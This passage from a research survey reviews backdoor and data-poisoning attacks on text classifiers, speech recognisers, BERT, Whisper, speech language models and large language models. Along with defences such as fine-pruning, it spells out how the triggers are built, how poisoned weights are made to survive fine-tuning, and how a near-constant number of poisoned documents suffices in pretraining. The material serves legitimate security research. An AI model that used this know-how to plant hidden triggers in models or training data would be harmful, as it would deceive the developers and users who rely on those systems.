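Newer attacks on text classifiers mostly extend these ideas. Qi, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Turn the Combination Lock*, let the attack learn which words to replace with synonyms. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) describes an attack that inserts no trigger and keeps the correct label on every poisoned example, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. This attack lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points on average, more than Dai and Chen's attack did in any setting.

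*Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) goes further than the context-aware trigger words in *BadNL* by generating a different trigger for each input. On film-review sentences, the texts with these triggers stayed closer in meaning to the originals than the *Hidden Killer* paraphrases did, with a similarity score of 0.79 against 0.72. In some cases the attack succeeded slightly less often than older ones.

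*Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) combines the subordinate-clause structure from *Hidden Killer* with the subjunctive mood. Other attackers use large language models to write more fluent poisoned texts. But *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) notes that such attacks usually rely on abstract features such as style or structure, which remain less effective than trigger words.

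Researchers still test defences against the older designs. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) uses the *Hidden Killer* structure and texts rewritten in the style of poetry or the Bible. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses rare words, a fixed phrase and the *Hidden Killer* structure, each applied to 10% of the training examples outside the target class. In a training set with two classes of equal size, that is 5% of all examples, the highest rate that Dai and Chen tried. An attacker who follows Dai and Chen can succeed with far fewer poisoned examples, which may make them harder to find.

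## Poisoning the training data of a speech recogniser

An attacker can poison a speech recogniser's training data by mixing a sound into some of the recordings and changing their labels, much as they would alter and relabel text to poison a sentiment classifier. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg did this in *Fine-Pruning* (2018), using the spoken-digit recordings from the trojaning study, whose first author is a different Liu. They wanted a backdoor to test a removal method on, so they report both the attack and the results of trying to remove it.

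### Turning each digit into the next

The attacked network was AlexNet, a convolutional network known from image recognition. Its training set contained 3,000 recordings of spoken digits, 300 of each, plus 300 poisoned recordings with a fixed noise mixed in, which made up 9.1% of the total. Each poisoned recording was labelled as the next digit, so "three" with the noise was labelled "four", and "nine" was labelled "zero". On 1,684 test recordings, the network identified 99% of digits correctly without the noise. With the noise, it gave the attacker's intended digit 77% of the time.

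The paper gives no accuracy for the same network trained without the poisoned recordings. No network can score above 100%, so the backdoor probably lowered accuracy by at most a little over one percentage point. It may still have doubled the number of errors, for instance if a clean network would have scored 99.5%.

The success rate needs almost no correction, because a "three" with the noise added counts as a success only if the network outputs "four". A clean network would seldom make that particular mistake unless the noise itself caused it.

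A rate of 77% is low for such heavy poisoning, probably because the network has to detect the noise and still recognise the digit, whereas with a single target class it can ignore the digit. In *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raised their poisoning rate from 1% to 15% for this kind of rule because they considered it harder to learn. Even then, their success rates ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the word.

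### Removing the digit backdoor

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg observed that the noise activates neurons that stay almost inactive on ordinary recordings. Their defence starts by deleting such neurons, which is called pruning. The defender runs clean recordings through the network, ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by average activation, and deletes them one at a time, starting with the least active. The first deletions change nothing, because those neurons respond to neither the digits nor the noise. The next ones weaken the backdoor. The defender stops when further deletions start to lower clean accuracy. Pruning cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 13% when clean accuracy was allowed to fall by about four points.

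An attacker who expects the defender to prune the network can evade this defence. They train a clean network, prune it, train the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and restore the deleted neurons with settings that keep them inactive. The defender's first deletions then remove only these inactive neurons. Against this version, pruning had to lower clean accuracy by 55 points to reduce the attack's success rate to 13%.

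Fine-tuning on clean recordings also works poorly by itself, because it barely changes the weights of neurons that are inactive on those recordings. The gradients for those weights are close to zero. The combined method first prunes neurons that only the backdoor uses, then fine-tunes to change the neurons that the backdoor shares with ordinary recognition.

| Defence | Ordinary attack: clean accuracy | Ordinary attack: success | Attack designed to survive pruning: clean accuracy | Attack designed to survive pruning: success |
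|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 77.0% | 98.8% | 78.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 99.0% | 43.5% | 98.8% | 52.0% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 98.8% | 2.0% | 98.6% | 0.0% |

The combined method lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points, or about three test recordings. The success rate counts only stamped recordings that the network classifies as the next digit, so some of the others may still be classified as a different wrong digit. The paper does not report how many stamped recordings the repaired network classifies correctly. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also concede that an attacker might find a backdoor that fine-tuning does not remove, and they tested only convolutional networks.

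### Choosing the trigger sound

An attacker who poisons the data can choose almost any sound, rather than computing a noise as in the trojaning study. The attacker has to balance how reliably the sound works against how easily somebody notices it. Most choose the same sound for every recording. *FlowMur* (2023), itself an audio attack, points out that a sound tailored to each recording is stealthier but takes more time and requires access to the recording beforehand.

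Quieter triggers are harder to hear but also harder for the network to learn. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, mixed the sound of rain into one-second recordings of spoken commands. At a tenth of its original amplitude (20 decibels quieter), the rain still worked on more than 85% of the recordings that contained it. At eight tenths of the original amplitude, it worked on nearly all of them. Longer triggers also worked more often. A tenth of a second of rain worked more than 90% of the time, and 0.8 seconds worked almost always.

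A trigger's position in the recording matters mainly when the trigger is short. Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, found that a small convolutional network had the most trouble learning a short tone when it was in the middle of a recording, where it overlaps the spoken word. But that is a good place to hide a sound from people, because loud speech masks a brief noise. Cai and colleagues insert their signal in the loudest stretch of each recording. Its position therefore varies between recordings, which makes it harder to find by searching for a clip that the recordings share.

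If the attacker picks a frequency far above speech, the trigger doesn't interfere with the word and people may not hear it. It is also the easiest trigger to remove, because a filter can cut those frequencies without harming the speech. A noise in the same range as speech gets through the filter but is audible. The attacker can make an audible trigger less suspicious by using a sound that people expect, such as rain, but that sound may also occur when the attacker doesn't want it to.

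Noise reduction software is another obstacle. *GhostWord* (2026), which attacks a transcription system with a simple added noise, names triggers that survive noise reduction as a goal for future work. It also notes that some users avoid noise reduction because it can lower accuracy on ordinary speech.

### Tones too high to hear

Koffas and colleagues used a pure tone at 21 kHz, above the range of human hearing. A digital recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate, the number of times per second that it measures the sound wave. The tone can therefore reach a recogniser only if the sampling rate is above 42 kHz. Speech recognisers commonly use 16 kHz, which covers frequencies up to 8 kHz.

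At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, a 21 kHz tone completes 21/16 of a cycle between measurements, which is one whole cycle plus 5/16. A 5 kHz tone completes 5/16 of a cycle. The extra whole cycle doesn't change the measurements, so the two tones produce the same numbers, and the inaudible 21 kHz tone would become an audible 5 kHz one. Recording equipment normally prevents this by first filtering out everything above half the sampling rate, which removes the 21 kHz tone.

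The commands in this experiment came from Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second recordings of single words, sampled at 16 kHz. Koffas and colleagues converted all of them to 44.1 kHz so they could add the tone. They note that public speech-to-text services accept this rate, although it is unusual for speech.

The conversion makes the results look better than a real attack's might. It adds no new sound above 8 kHz, so ordinary recordings have almost no energy around 21 kHz, and the model can identify the trigger from any energy there. Recordings made at 44.1 kHz would contain some noise at those frequencies. The study also assumes that the attacker can add only a few poisoned recordings. But Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that if the data has a lower sampling rate, the attacker would have to modify the whole training set, as the conversion does.

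The researchers used two versions of the collection, one with 10 words and 21,312 recordings, the other with 30 words and 58,252 recordings. They tested three networks: a small convolutional network, a larger one taken from the trojaning study, and an LSTM with an attention layer. The tone lasted between 20 milliseconds and a full second and came at the beginning, middle or end of the recording. Sometimes they split it into five pieces spread across the recording. They ran each experiment 15 times, far more than most of the early studies did.

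The table compares each clean network with the average of the backdoored ones at the highest poisoning level listed for it.

| Network | Words | Poisoned recordings | Clean model | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 10 | 80 | 90.13% | 90.14% |
| Small convolutional | 30 | 80 | 87.58% | 87.47% |
| Large convolutional | 10 | 80 | 95.71% | 95.85% |
| Large convolutional | 30 | 80 | 95.14% | 93.52% |
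| LSTM | 10 | 160 | 91.27% | 90.72% |
| LSTM | 30 | 160 | 91.45% | 91.77% |

Most of the differences are small enough to be chance, but the large network with 30 words is an exception. Its accuracy fell steadily as the number of poisoned recordings rose from 20 to 80, ending 1.6 points below the clean model's, which means a third more errors. The reported spread also grew from 0.5 points for the clean model to 3.6, so some backdoored versions probably did much worse than the average. Koffas and colleagues call the differences for the convolutional networks negligible, which fits the other three rows but not this one.

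According to the abstract, poisoning less than 1% of the data is enough for a 100% success rate. With 80 poisoned recordings, which is 0.59% of the training data for 10 words and 0.21% for 30, the long tones work almost every time on the convolutional networks. Even 20 poisoned recordings give a high success rate with a long tone. An unbroken 20-millisecond tone in the middle of the recording needs about 200, which is roughly 0.5% of the 30-word training set but 1.5% of the 10-word set. The LSTM is harder to attack, and even with 200 poisoned recordings its attention layer did not pick out the 20-millisecond tone. The abstract's claim therefore holds only for favourable combinations of network and trigger.

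Short tones are hard to learn because they affect so little of the recogniser's input. The recogniser summarises the recording in overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one every 10 milliseconds, so a 20-millisecond tone affects only four or five of about a hundred windows. Splitting the tone into pieces spreads it over more windows, and this worked better than an unbroken tone of the same total length, especially on the small network and the LSTM.

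The researchers included recordings of the target word when they measured success, but with ten or more words this hardly changes the best results.

Xin and colleagues tried the 21 kHz tone on Speech Commands at its original 16 kHz sampling rate. It worked on only 14.6% of stamped recordings with a convolutional network and 2.5% with an LSTM, yet clean accuracy still fell by 1.9 and 3.4 points respectively. If the tone had vanished from the recordings, the poisoned examples were ordinary speech with wrong labels, which would teach the network errors but no trigger.

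Cai and colleagues, however, report success rates of 95% to 99% for an ultrasonic trigger on the same collection. Koffas is a co-author, so they may have raised the sampling rate as in the earlier study, but they don't say.

### Rain, whistles and bird calls

Everyday sounds avoid the sampling problem because they lie within the range that ordinary recordings capture. Xin and colleagues took rain, a whistle and a bird call from public sound files and mixed them into 5% of the training data. Each sound lasted as long as the recording. These are the results for ten words from Speech Commands, with random noise for comparison:

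| Trigger | Convolutional: clean accuracy | Convolutional: success | LSTM: clean accuracy | LSTM: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 92.82% | – | 92.94% | – |
| Rain | 92.24% | 99.22% | 90.78% | 97.74% |
| Whistle | 93.02% | 99.94% | 92.42% | 99.97% |
| Bird call | 92.95% | 99.38% | 91.18% | 96.13% |
| Random noise | 92.68% | 100% | 89.98% | 99.98% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that their attack does not compromise accuracy on ordinary recordings. Their figures support this for the convolutional network, but the LSTM lost 2.2 points with rain, an increase of about 31% in errors, and 1.8 points with the bird call. Chance could explain part of the loss. Xin and colleagues do not report repeated runs, and the clean LSTMs that Koffas and colleagues trained on ten words varied by about 1.2 points from run to run. All the triggers lowered the LSTM's accuracy, but they were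 all compared with a single clean model.

The attack also worked on a data set of eating sounds, where the task is to identify which of 20 foods is being eaten. Its success rate ranged from 96.8% for the bird call to 99.8% for rain, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the clean model's 97.3%.

The rain trigger passed 90% success with about 400 poisoned recordings (a poisoning rate of 2%), whereas a one-second inaudible tone needed only 20 for a high success rate. Speech and background noise can mask rain because they share its frequencies, but they did not overlap with the tone.

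An attacker can also mix the sound only into recordings of the target word, leaving their labels correct. At a poisoning rate of 5%, this attack succeeded on more than 90% of stamped recordings with the convolutional network, but the LSTM needed a higher rate.

Xin and colleagues consider it an advantage that real rain could activate the backdoor without the attacker being present. Such an activation is also a false trigger, which could expose the backdoor. They acknowledge that common sounds such as rain activate the backdoor easily but make it easier to detect, while rarer sounds such as thunder make it harder both to activate and to detect.

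Suppose a tenth of all commands are spoken while rain is audible, and the rain activates the backdoor half the time. The device would then misrecognise close to one command in twenty, even if the model had passed an accuracy test on recordings made indoors in dry weather. The user might blame the weather or the microphone, but would probably stop trusting the device.

The study does not establish how often this would happen, because its digital tests add the attacker's own sound file to each recording, while real rain varies in loudness and character. A test for false triggers would need many other recordings of rain and of similar noises, such as a shower or a frying pan. If the backdoor responds to only one rain recording, it will seldom fire by accident, but it also won't activate on its own when it rains.

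Everyday sounds may also be more noticeable than they seem. Cai and colleagues asked ten people whether recordings with triggers sounded natural, using five recordings per attack. No listener judged any recording natural for one earlier attack, which Cai and colleagues group with those using music and environmental noise. Ordinary recordings and those with an ultrasonic trigger were judged natural every time. Fifty judgements per attack are few, and the listeners were looking for something odd, but rain that starts and stops with a single word may well sound edited.

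### From added sounds to altered voices

Later attacks change the voice itself. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026) calls triggers that add noise "perturbation triggers" and those that alter pitch, timbre (the quality that distinguishes one voice from another) or rhythm "component triggers". One reason for the change is that a filter that keeps only speech can remove a trigger such as rain or a whistle. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), triggers that are part of the speech withstand such filters.

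Cai and colleagues tested one trigger based on pitch and another based on timbre. The pitch trigger raised the whole recording by five semitones, which multiplies its frequencies by about 1.33, and hid a short high-pitched signal in the loudest part. The timbre trigger converted the recording to a chosen person's voice. With 1% of the data poisoned, each trigger worked on more than 90% of the recordings that contained it, across four networks and two sets of words, and accuracy on clean recordings was always within one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's. Listeners judged 98% of the recordings with altered pitch and all of those with altered timbre to be natural.

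The pitch backdoor can also work with only part of its trigger. When Cai and colleagues raised the pitch but left out the hidden signal, the backdoor still worked on 65% of recordings in the ten-word set and 71% in the 30-word set. They count this as resistance to filtering. It also suggests that a person with a naturally high voice might activate the backdoor by accident, a possibility they do not test.

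In *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Yao, Yang and colleagues change the speed of speech while keeping its pitch, for example by repeating slices of the spectrogram. On one version of Speech Commands, 150 to 200 poisoned recordings gave success rates above 99.9% and changed clean accuracy by about half a point. On a larger version, clean accuracy changed by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

*SPBA* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) generates the poisoned recordings with a speech language model, which can read a text aloud in the voice or mood of a sample recording. It plants up to five backdoors at once, with triggers such as a particular woman's voice or an angry tone. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on spoken commands and changed clean accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points. But the method also alters the training procedure to balance the tasks, so the attacker must control training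 as well as the data. Without the altered training, the attack needed at least twice as many poisoned recordings and changed clean accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points.

The 2025 study's comparison with older triggers deserves little weight. Its results for an ultrasonic trigger on three word recognisers match the 2024 study's results for three emotion-recognition networks to the last digit.

### Through a loudspeaker and a microphone

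The success rates above come from digital tests, in which the researchers alter the sound file and feed it straight to the network. An over-the-air test instead plays the sound through a loudspeaker and records it with a microphone. The loudspeaker may distort the trigger, the room adds echoes and noise, and the sound weakens with distance.

Koffas and colleagues trained a backdoored version of their small network with 80 poisoned recordings and a one-second tone, their strongest setting. They put it into an Android application that recognises ten words and ran the application on a Huawei phone. They then played the 21 kHz tone from a laptop or from inexpensive home-cinema speakers, at distances of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. Nobody spoke in the first experiment, and in the second someone said the nine words other than the target while the tone was playing.

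The backdoor worked only in silence, because the tone was quieter than the voice at every distance. With the laptop, it worked reliably only when the phone was right next to the laptop. With the home-cinema speakers, it worked more than 80% of the time at up to one metre. If each of the 15 repetitions was a single attempt, that means at least 13 successes, and the true rate could be as low as about 60%. Koffas and colleagues add that success rose when the person talking was quieter or further from the phone, which suggests that the tone sometimes worked over soft speech.

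When the tone plays and nobody is speaking, the phone recognises a command that nobody gave. This could do harm if the command switches something off, but it does not show that the tone can change how the phone recognises speech at normal volume, which is what the digital tests measured. The study also does not report how a clean network responds to the same tone.

Xin and colleagues recorded people speaking while cicadas sang and used the recordings as poisoned training examples. They report that the success rate remained high in real conditions. They do not describe the microphone, the distance or the number of speakers, so it is hard to judge how varied those conditions were.

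Cai and colleagues played their altered recordings through computer speakers at the volume of normal conversation and recorded them with a smartphone half a metre away. Averaged over the four networks, the pitch trigger worked 53% of the time, compared with 93% in the digital tests on ten words, and the timbre trigger worked 80% of the time, compared with 97%. They think the phone failed to capture the high-pitched signal properly. They do not report how well the networks recognised ordinary recordings played the same way, so it is unclear how much playing and re-recording the sound reduced accuracy in general.

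An attacker can play rain or a tone while the victim is talking, but cannot change the victim's pitch or timbre. To use a pitch or timbre trigger over the air, the attacker has to play a complete altered command. An attacker who can do that could also play the target word. The backdoor therefore helps only if people are listening, because they hear a harmless word while the device acts on a different one.

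## Whether a backdoor survives retraining and appears in larger pretrained models

In most attacks so far, the backdoored model was small and its user did not train it further. Fine-tuning a downloaded model changes weights that the backdoor may depend on. Many users also start from a much larger model that someone else pretrained on general text or speech.

### An age recogniser retrained for gender

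Liu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives retraining in 2018, but only with images. They took a backdoored network that sorts photographs of faces into eight age ranges and retrained its last two layers to recognise gender. The final layer only turns scores into probabilities and has no weights, so the retraining changed the weights of just one layer. It did not change the convolutional layer they had used to compute the trigger.

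| Gender model retrained from | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on stamped photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean age model | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Backdoored age model | 76.2% | 56.0% |

Even the clean model loses 1.9 points when the trigger patch is present, so the backdoor accounts for about 18 of the 20 points that the backdoored model loses.

This shows that the trigger still disrupts the model, but not that the attacker still controls the label. The target class was an age range, which is no longer one of the model's labels, so Liu and colleagues count the attack as successful if the trigger lowers accuracy. If the photographs show equal numbers of men and women, a model that guessed at random would score 50%, but so would one that labelled every stamped face female, which an attacker could exploit. They report only the accuracy, so it is unclear whether the 56% comes from something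 close to random guessing or from a consistent shift towards one label.

### Designing a backdoor to survive fine-tuning

Retraining one layer is a mild test, because people who fine-tune a language model such as BERT usually change all its weights. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested whether a backdoor can survive fine-tuning of all the weights. Their attacker alters BERT's pretrained weights and publishes them, and the victim fine-tunes the model on sentiment data. The attacker wants the finished classifier to label negative sentences as positive when they contain a rare token such as "cf".

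The simple attack is to train the model on stamped examples before publishing it. This reduces a poisoning loss, which is low when stamped inputs receive the target label. The victim's fine-tuning reduces a different loss, and a step that helps the victim may undo the attacker's work. For a small step,

change in poisoning loss ≈ −step × (poisoning gradient · fine-tuning gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the products. Suppose the model has two weights, the poisoning gradient is (3, −1) and the fine-tuning gradient is (−2, 1). The products sum to −7, so a fine-tuning step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the poisoning loss by about 0.07 and weakens the backdoor. If the fine-tuning gradient were (2, 1), the sum would be 5, and the victim would unknowingly strengthen the backdoor.

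The attacker therefore searches for weights at which the two gradients don't conflict, by minimising

poisoning loss + λ × max(0, −(poisoning gradient · fine-tuning gradient))

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is 7λ in the first case and zero in the second. To calculate it, the attacker needs the victim's training data or something similar. It also only considers the first step away from the published weights, whereas fine-tuning takes many steps and the gradients change along the way.

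A second technique relies on the trigger being rare, because fine-tuning barely changes the embedding of a word that hardly ever occurs in the victim's data. The attacker picks ten words typical of positive reviews, such as "great", and averages their embeddings in a model fine-tuned on clean data. The attacker then replaces the embedding of the trigger "cf" with this average, so it is close to the embeddings of positive words before any training on examples containing the trigger.

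In the main test, the victim fine-tunes on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The attacker has either the same data or a different set of reviews, and inserts one trigger word into each altered sentence. The harsher settings use a learning rate 2.5 times as high and update the weights after every 8 examples instead of 32.

| Attack | Attacker's data | Usual settings: clean accuracy | Usual settings: success | Harsher settings: clean accuracy | Harsher settings: success |
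|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 92.9% | 4.2% | 90.9% | 6.3% |
| Simple | SST-2 | 91.5% | 100% | 89.5% | 39.5% |
| Penalty | SST-2 | 93.1% | 100% | 90.2% | 50.5% |
| Penalty and new embedding | SST-2 | 92.3% | 100% | 90.7% | 63.1% |
| Simple | IMDB | 83.1% | 14.5% | 76.6% | 10.3% |
| Penalty | IMDB | 92.7% | 99.8% | 89.8% | 29.6% |
| Penalty and new embedding | IMDB | 92.2% | 100% | 90.1% | 52.8% |

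With the usual settings, even the simple attack survived completely when the attacker had the victim's data. It also survived when the attacker used Yelp business reviews or Amazon product reviews, and failed only with IMDB reviews. So a backdoor with a rare trigger can easily survive ordinary fine-tuning. Where the simple attack survived, the extra techniques mainly protected clean accuracy.

The harsher settings weakened every version. Across the four sources of data, the full method's success fell to between 50% and 63%, or between 47% and 61% after the base-rate correction. Most of the drop came from the higher learning rate, which on its own cut success to 65%, while smaller batches alone left it at 99.7%. The harsher settings also have a drawback for the victim, because they lowered the clean model's accuracy by two points.

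Under these settings the new embedding helped more consistently than the penalty. With Yelp and Amazon reviews, the penalty alone gave success rates of 14.3% and 10.3%, worse than the simple attack, while the new embedding alone gave 30% to 39%. Kurita and colleagues conclude that the two techniques complement each other, and the results from three of the four data sources support this. The exception is Amazon reviews, where the simple attack plus the new embedding had a slightly higher success rate than the full method (57.2% against 55.8%), but lower clean accuracy.

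With the usual settings, the full method lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points. The test set has only 872 sentences, so the standard error is about 0.9 points and these drops could be due to chance. Kurita and colleagues also tuned the attack on IMDB data to keep the loss of accuracy below two points. The claim that the victim would notice nothing is plausible, but this test is too small to measure the loss to within a point.

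Survival also depended on the task. When the victim trained BERT to detect toxic posts, the full method still worked on 82% to 100% of them under the harsher settings. For spam detection, it worked on only about 60% of spam emails under the usual settings, even when the attacker had the victim's data and put 30 trigger words in each email. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam emails contain too many obvious signs of spam for the trigger to outweigh.

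They also replaced the rare tokens with the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia. The backdoor worked every time, and accuracy on clean text was 92%. A company could use this to make a classifier label criticism of it as praise. The attacker wants ordinary writers to activate the backdoor by naming the company, which would be a false trigger in another attack.

### Poisoning rate or number of poisoned examples

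An attacker who can't publish altered weights may still be able to put documents on the web that end up in a model's pretraining data. Large models train on far more text, so the attack becomes impractical for them if it needs a fixed percentage of the data, but not if it needs a fixed number of documents.

The early sentiment studies can't distinguish these possibilities. Dai and Chen varied the number of poisoned reviews in a training set of fixed size, so the poisoning rate rose with the number. Later work often reports only rates. For instance, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests ten text attacks on BERT and two related models at rates from 1% to 30%.

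In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received more training text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers varied the number of poisoned documents separately from model size, using 100, 250 or 500. They trained three models for each configuration, 72 in all.

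Their backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and had nothing to do with sentiment. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is. If the trigger raised it by more than 50, they counted the attack as successful.

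With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the poisoning rate varied more than twentyfold with little effect on the result. The rises are averages over 300 prompts, so they don't show how often the trigger fails.

A second backdoor switched the model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues planted it by continuing to train a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. When the researchers tested phrases that looked similar to the trigger, the model seldom switched language.

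They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what Dai and Chen did. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

One possible reason is that clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken the link between trigger and target. If so, the finding may hold less well for triggers made of common words. The studies covered here did not test it on sentiment classifiers. If it also holds for them, an attacker who needs about 100 relabelled reviews among Dai and Chen's 10,000 might need roughly as many among a million, a poisoning rate of 0.01%.

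For speech, Koffas and colleagues needed about 200 poisoned recordings with their shortest tone in both of their data sets, although one set was nearly three times as large as the other. This may mean that the number needed does not grow with the size of the data set, but the two sets also had different numbers of words to recognise, so the comparison is not a clean test.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. They continued training the models that had the language-switching backdoor on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, and its rate of decline varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. They had only three such cases and draw no conclusion about the cause.

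### Poisoning Whisper

Unlike the early word recognisers, a transcription model outputs whole sentences, so a backdoor can insert a phrase of any length. Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sound*, tried this on the smallest version of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, which has 39 million parameters. OpenAI trained Whisper on more than half a million hours of speech.

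Bartolini and colleagues imagine a laboratory that wants to control a robotic vehicle by voice and fine-tunes Whisper on a downloaded set of spoken instructions. They built the set themselves from recordings of seven people, who each spoke 100 instructions, from "stop" to requests to fetch a ball and deliver it to a particular robot. The attacker needs the data to be good enough that people download it, so the researchers added copies of the training recordings with industrial and laboratory noise in the background. These copies also teach the model to cope with noise.

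To poison a recording, the attacker attaches an environmental sound to it and the target phrase to its transcript. Because the original transcript is kept rather than replaced, the model can transcribe everything the speaker said and still add a command that nobody gave. Bartolini and colleagues found Whisper highly vulnerable under several test conditions, so pretraining on a huge amount of clean speech did not protect the model from poisoned fine-tuning data.

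Because the trigger is a sound other than speech, the user can try to remove it before transcription. Bartolini and colleagues used a voice activity detector, a program that discards the parts of a recording that don't contain speech. The detector made the attack less successful, by an amount that depended on the sound and the test conditions.

### Which part of a speech language model carries the backdoor

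A speech language model answers written questions about a recording, such as what the speaker said or how they felt. Developers usually assemble one from parts that others have trained. An audio encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) examines which part holds a backdoor and whether the backdoor survives when someone reuses that part.

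Their trigger was a typewriter click lasting 220 milliseconds, as loud as the speech. They poisoned 5% of the training examples for transcription and 7.5% for the other tasks. The click was meant to make the model transcribe speech as "This is a malicious sentence" and label its emotion as "angry". They also attacked the model's estimates of gender and age. When they used their main encoder and trained all three parts on poisoned data, the attacks succeeded 94% to 99% of the time. With three other encoders, the rates ranged from 52% to 99%.

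A single click did not work for transcription because it affects only the nearby part of the recording, so Fortier and colleagues had to repeat it throughout. For emotion classification, where the model gives one answer for the whole recording, repeating the click lowered the attack's success by about ten points.

They then isolated the parts in two experiments. In the first, they trained only one part on poisoned data and kept clean versions of the other two fixed. In the second, they took one part from a fully backdoored model, kept it fixed and trained the other two on clean data, as a developer might after downloading that part.

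| Part | Only this part trained on poisoned data: transcription | Only this part trained on poisoned data: emotion | Backdoored part reused, others trained on clean data: transcription | Backdoored part reused, others trained on clean data: emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder | 95.9% | 90.1% | 0% | 63.5% |
| Connector | 59.0% | 85.3% | 0% | 19.1% |
| Language model | 0% | 57.1% | 0% | 17.2% |

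The encoder can contain the backdoor almost by itself, but reusing the encoder rarely transfers the backdoor. With a new connector trained on clean data, the transcription backdoor disappeared completely, even though the encoder's weights had not changed, and the gender and age backdoors failed too. Fortier and colleagues compared each stage's outputs for the same recording with and without the click. The backdoored encoder's outputs differed clearly. The clean-trained connector's outputs were almost identical for transcription, gender and age, but some of the difference remained for emotion.

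Fortier and colleagues suggest that emotion is different because its labels are ambiguous. A frightened voice could sound angry, whereas the target sentence contradicts what the speaker said, so clean training corrects it. This explanation fits all four tasks but remains a guess. The ambiguity also makes the lower emotion figures hard to interpret. The clean model mislabels about 39% of recordings, and the study does not report how often that model labels the stamped recordings "angry", so some of the 17% and 19% may be ordinary mistakes.

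The evidence on whether the backdoor harms performance on clean inputs is mixed. With the main encoder, the backdoored model transcribed speech slightly better than the clean one. But accuracy at recognizing emotion fell from 57.7% to 51.2% with one encoder and rose from 61.5% to 70.4% with another. Fortier and colleagues attribute such differences to natural variation. They may be right, since the emotion test used recordings of only about nine actors, but variation this large could also hide a real loss of several points.

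### A person's voice as the trigger

An attacker who uses a click or an environmental sound as the trigger has to get that sound into the victim's recording. *You Are the Trigger* removes that step by using one person's natural voice instead, so the attacker only has to alter the model and wait for that person to speak.

The difficulty is that a transcription model learns to write the same words whoever says them. The attack therefore has two phases. In the first, the attacker trains the model on speech from 251 people to transcribe and to identify the speaker, by minimising

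transcription loss + 0.3 × speaker-identification loss

In the second phase, the attacker relabels recordings of the target person with the phrase "I am hacked" and mixes them with correctly labelled speech from other people. In the main experiment, the target was the actor Judi Dench. The researchers used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes generated by a program that cloned her voice, then tested the model on real recordings from other sessions.

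The table gives averages over three runs. The last three columns show the word error rate on ordinary speech before and after the attack. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

| Model | Success | False activations, other speakers | LibriSpeech | FLEURS | VoxPopuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 3.5% → 4.2% | 6.7% → 13.2% | 12.5% → 16.2% |
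| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 2.4% → 3.1% | 9.2% → 10.3% | 13.1% → 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 3.5% → 3.9% | 5.9% → 30.9% | 13.8% → 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 5.8% → 1.9% | 9.9% → 26.3% | 12.9% → 10.4% |

Parakeet, a transcription model from Nvidia, lost little accuracy. Whisper's errors almost doubled on FLEURS, a collection the attacker did not use. LibriSpeech is the most favorable test for the attacker, who trained on speech from the same collection. On FLEURS, the two Qwen models, language models that accept audio, also wrote "I am hacked" for 26% and 19% of ordinary recordings, often enough for any user to notice.

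The study compares each backdoored model with the original, not with a copy given the same further training on clean labels. Some of the extra errors, which would affect users whatever their cause, may therefore come from 10,000 steps of training on a narrow set of recordings rather than from the backdoor.

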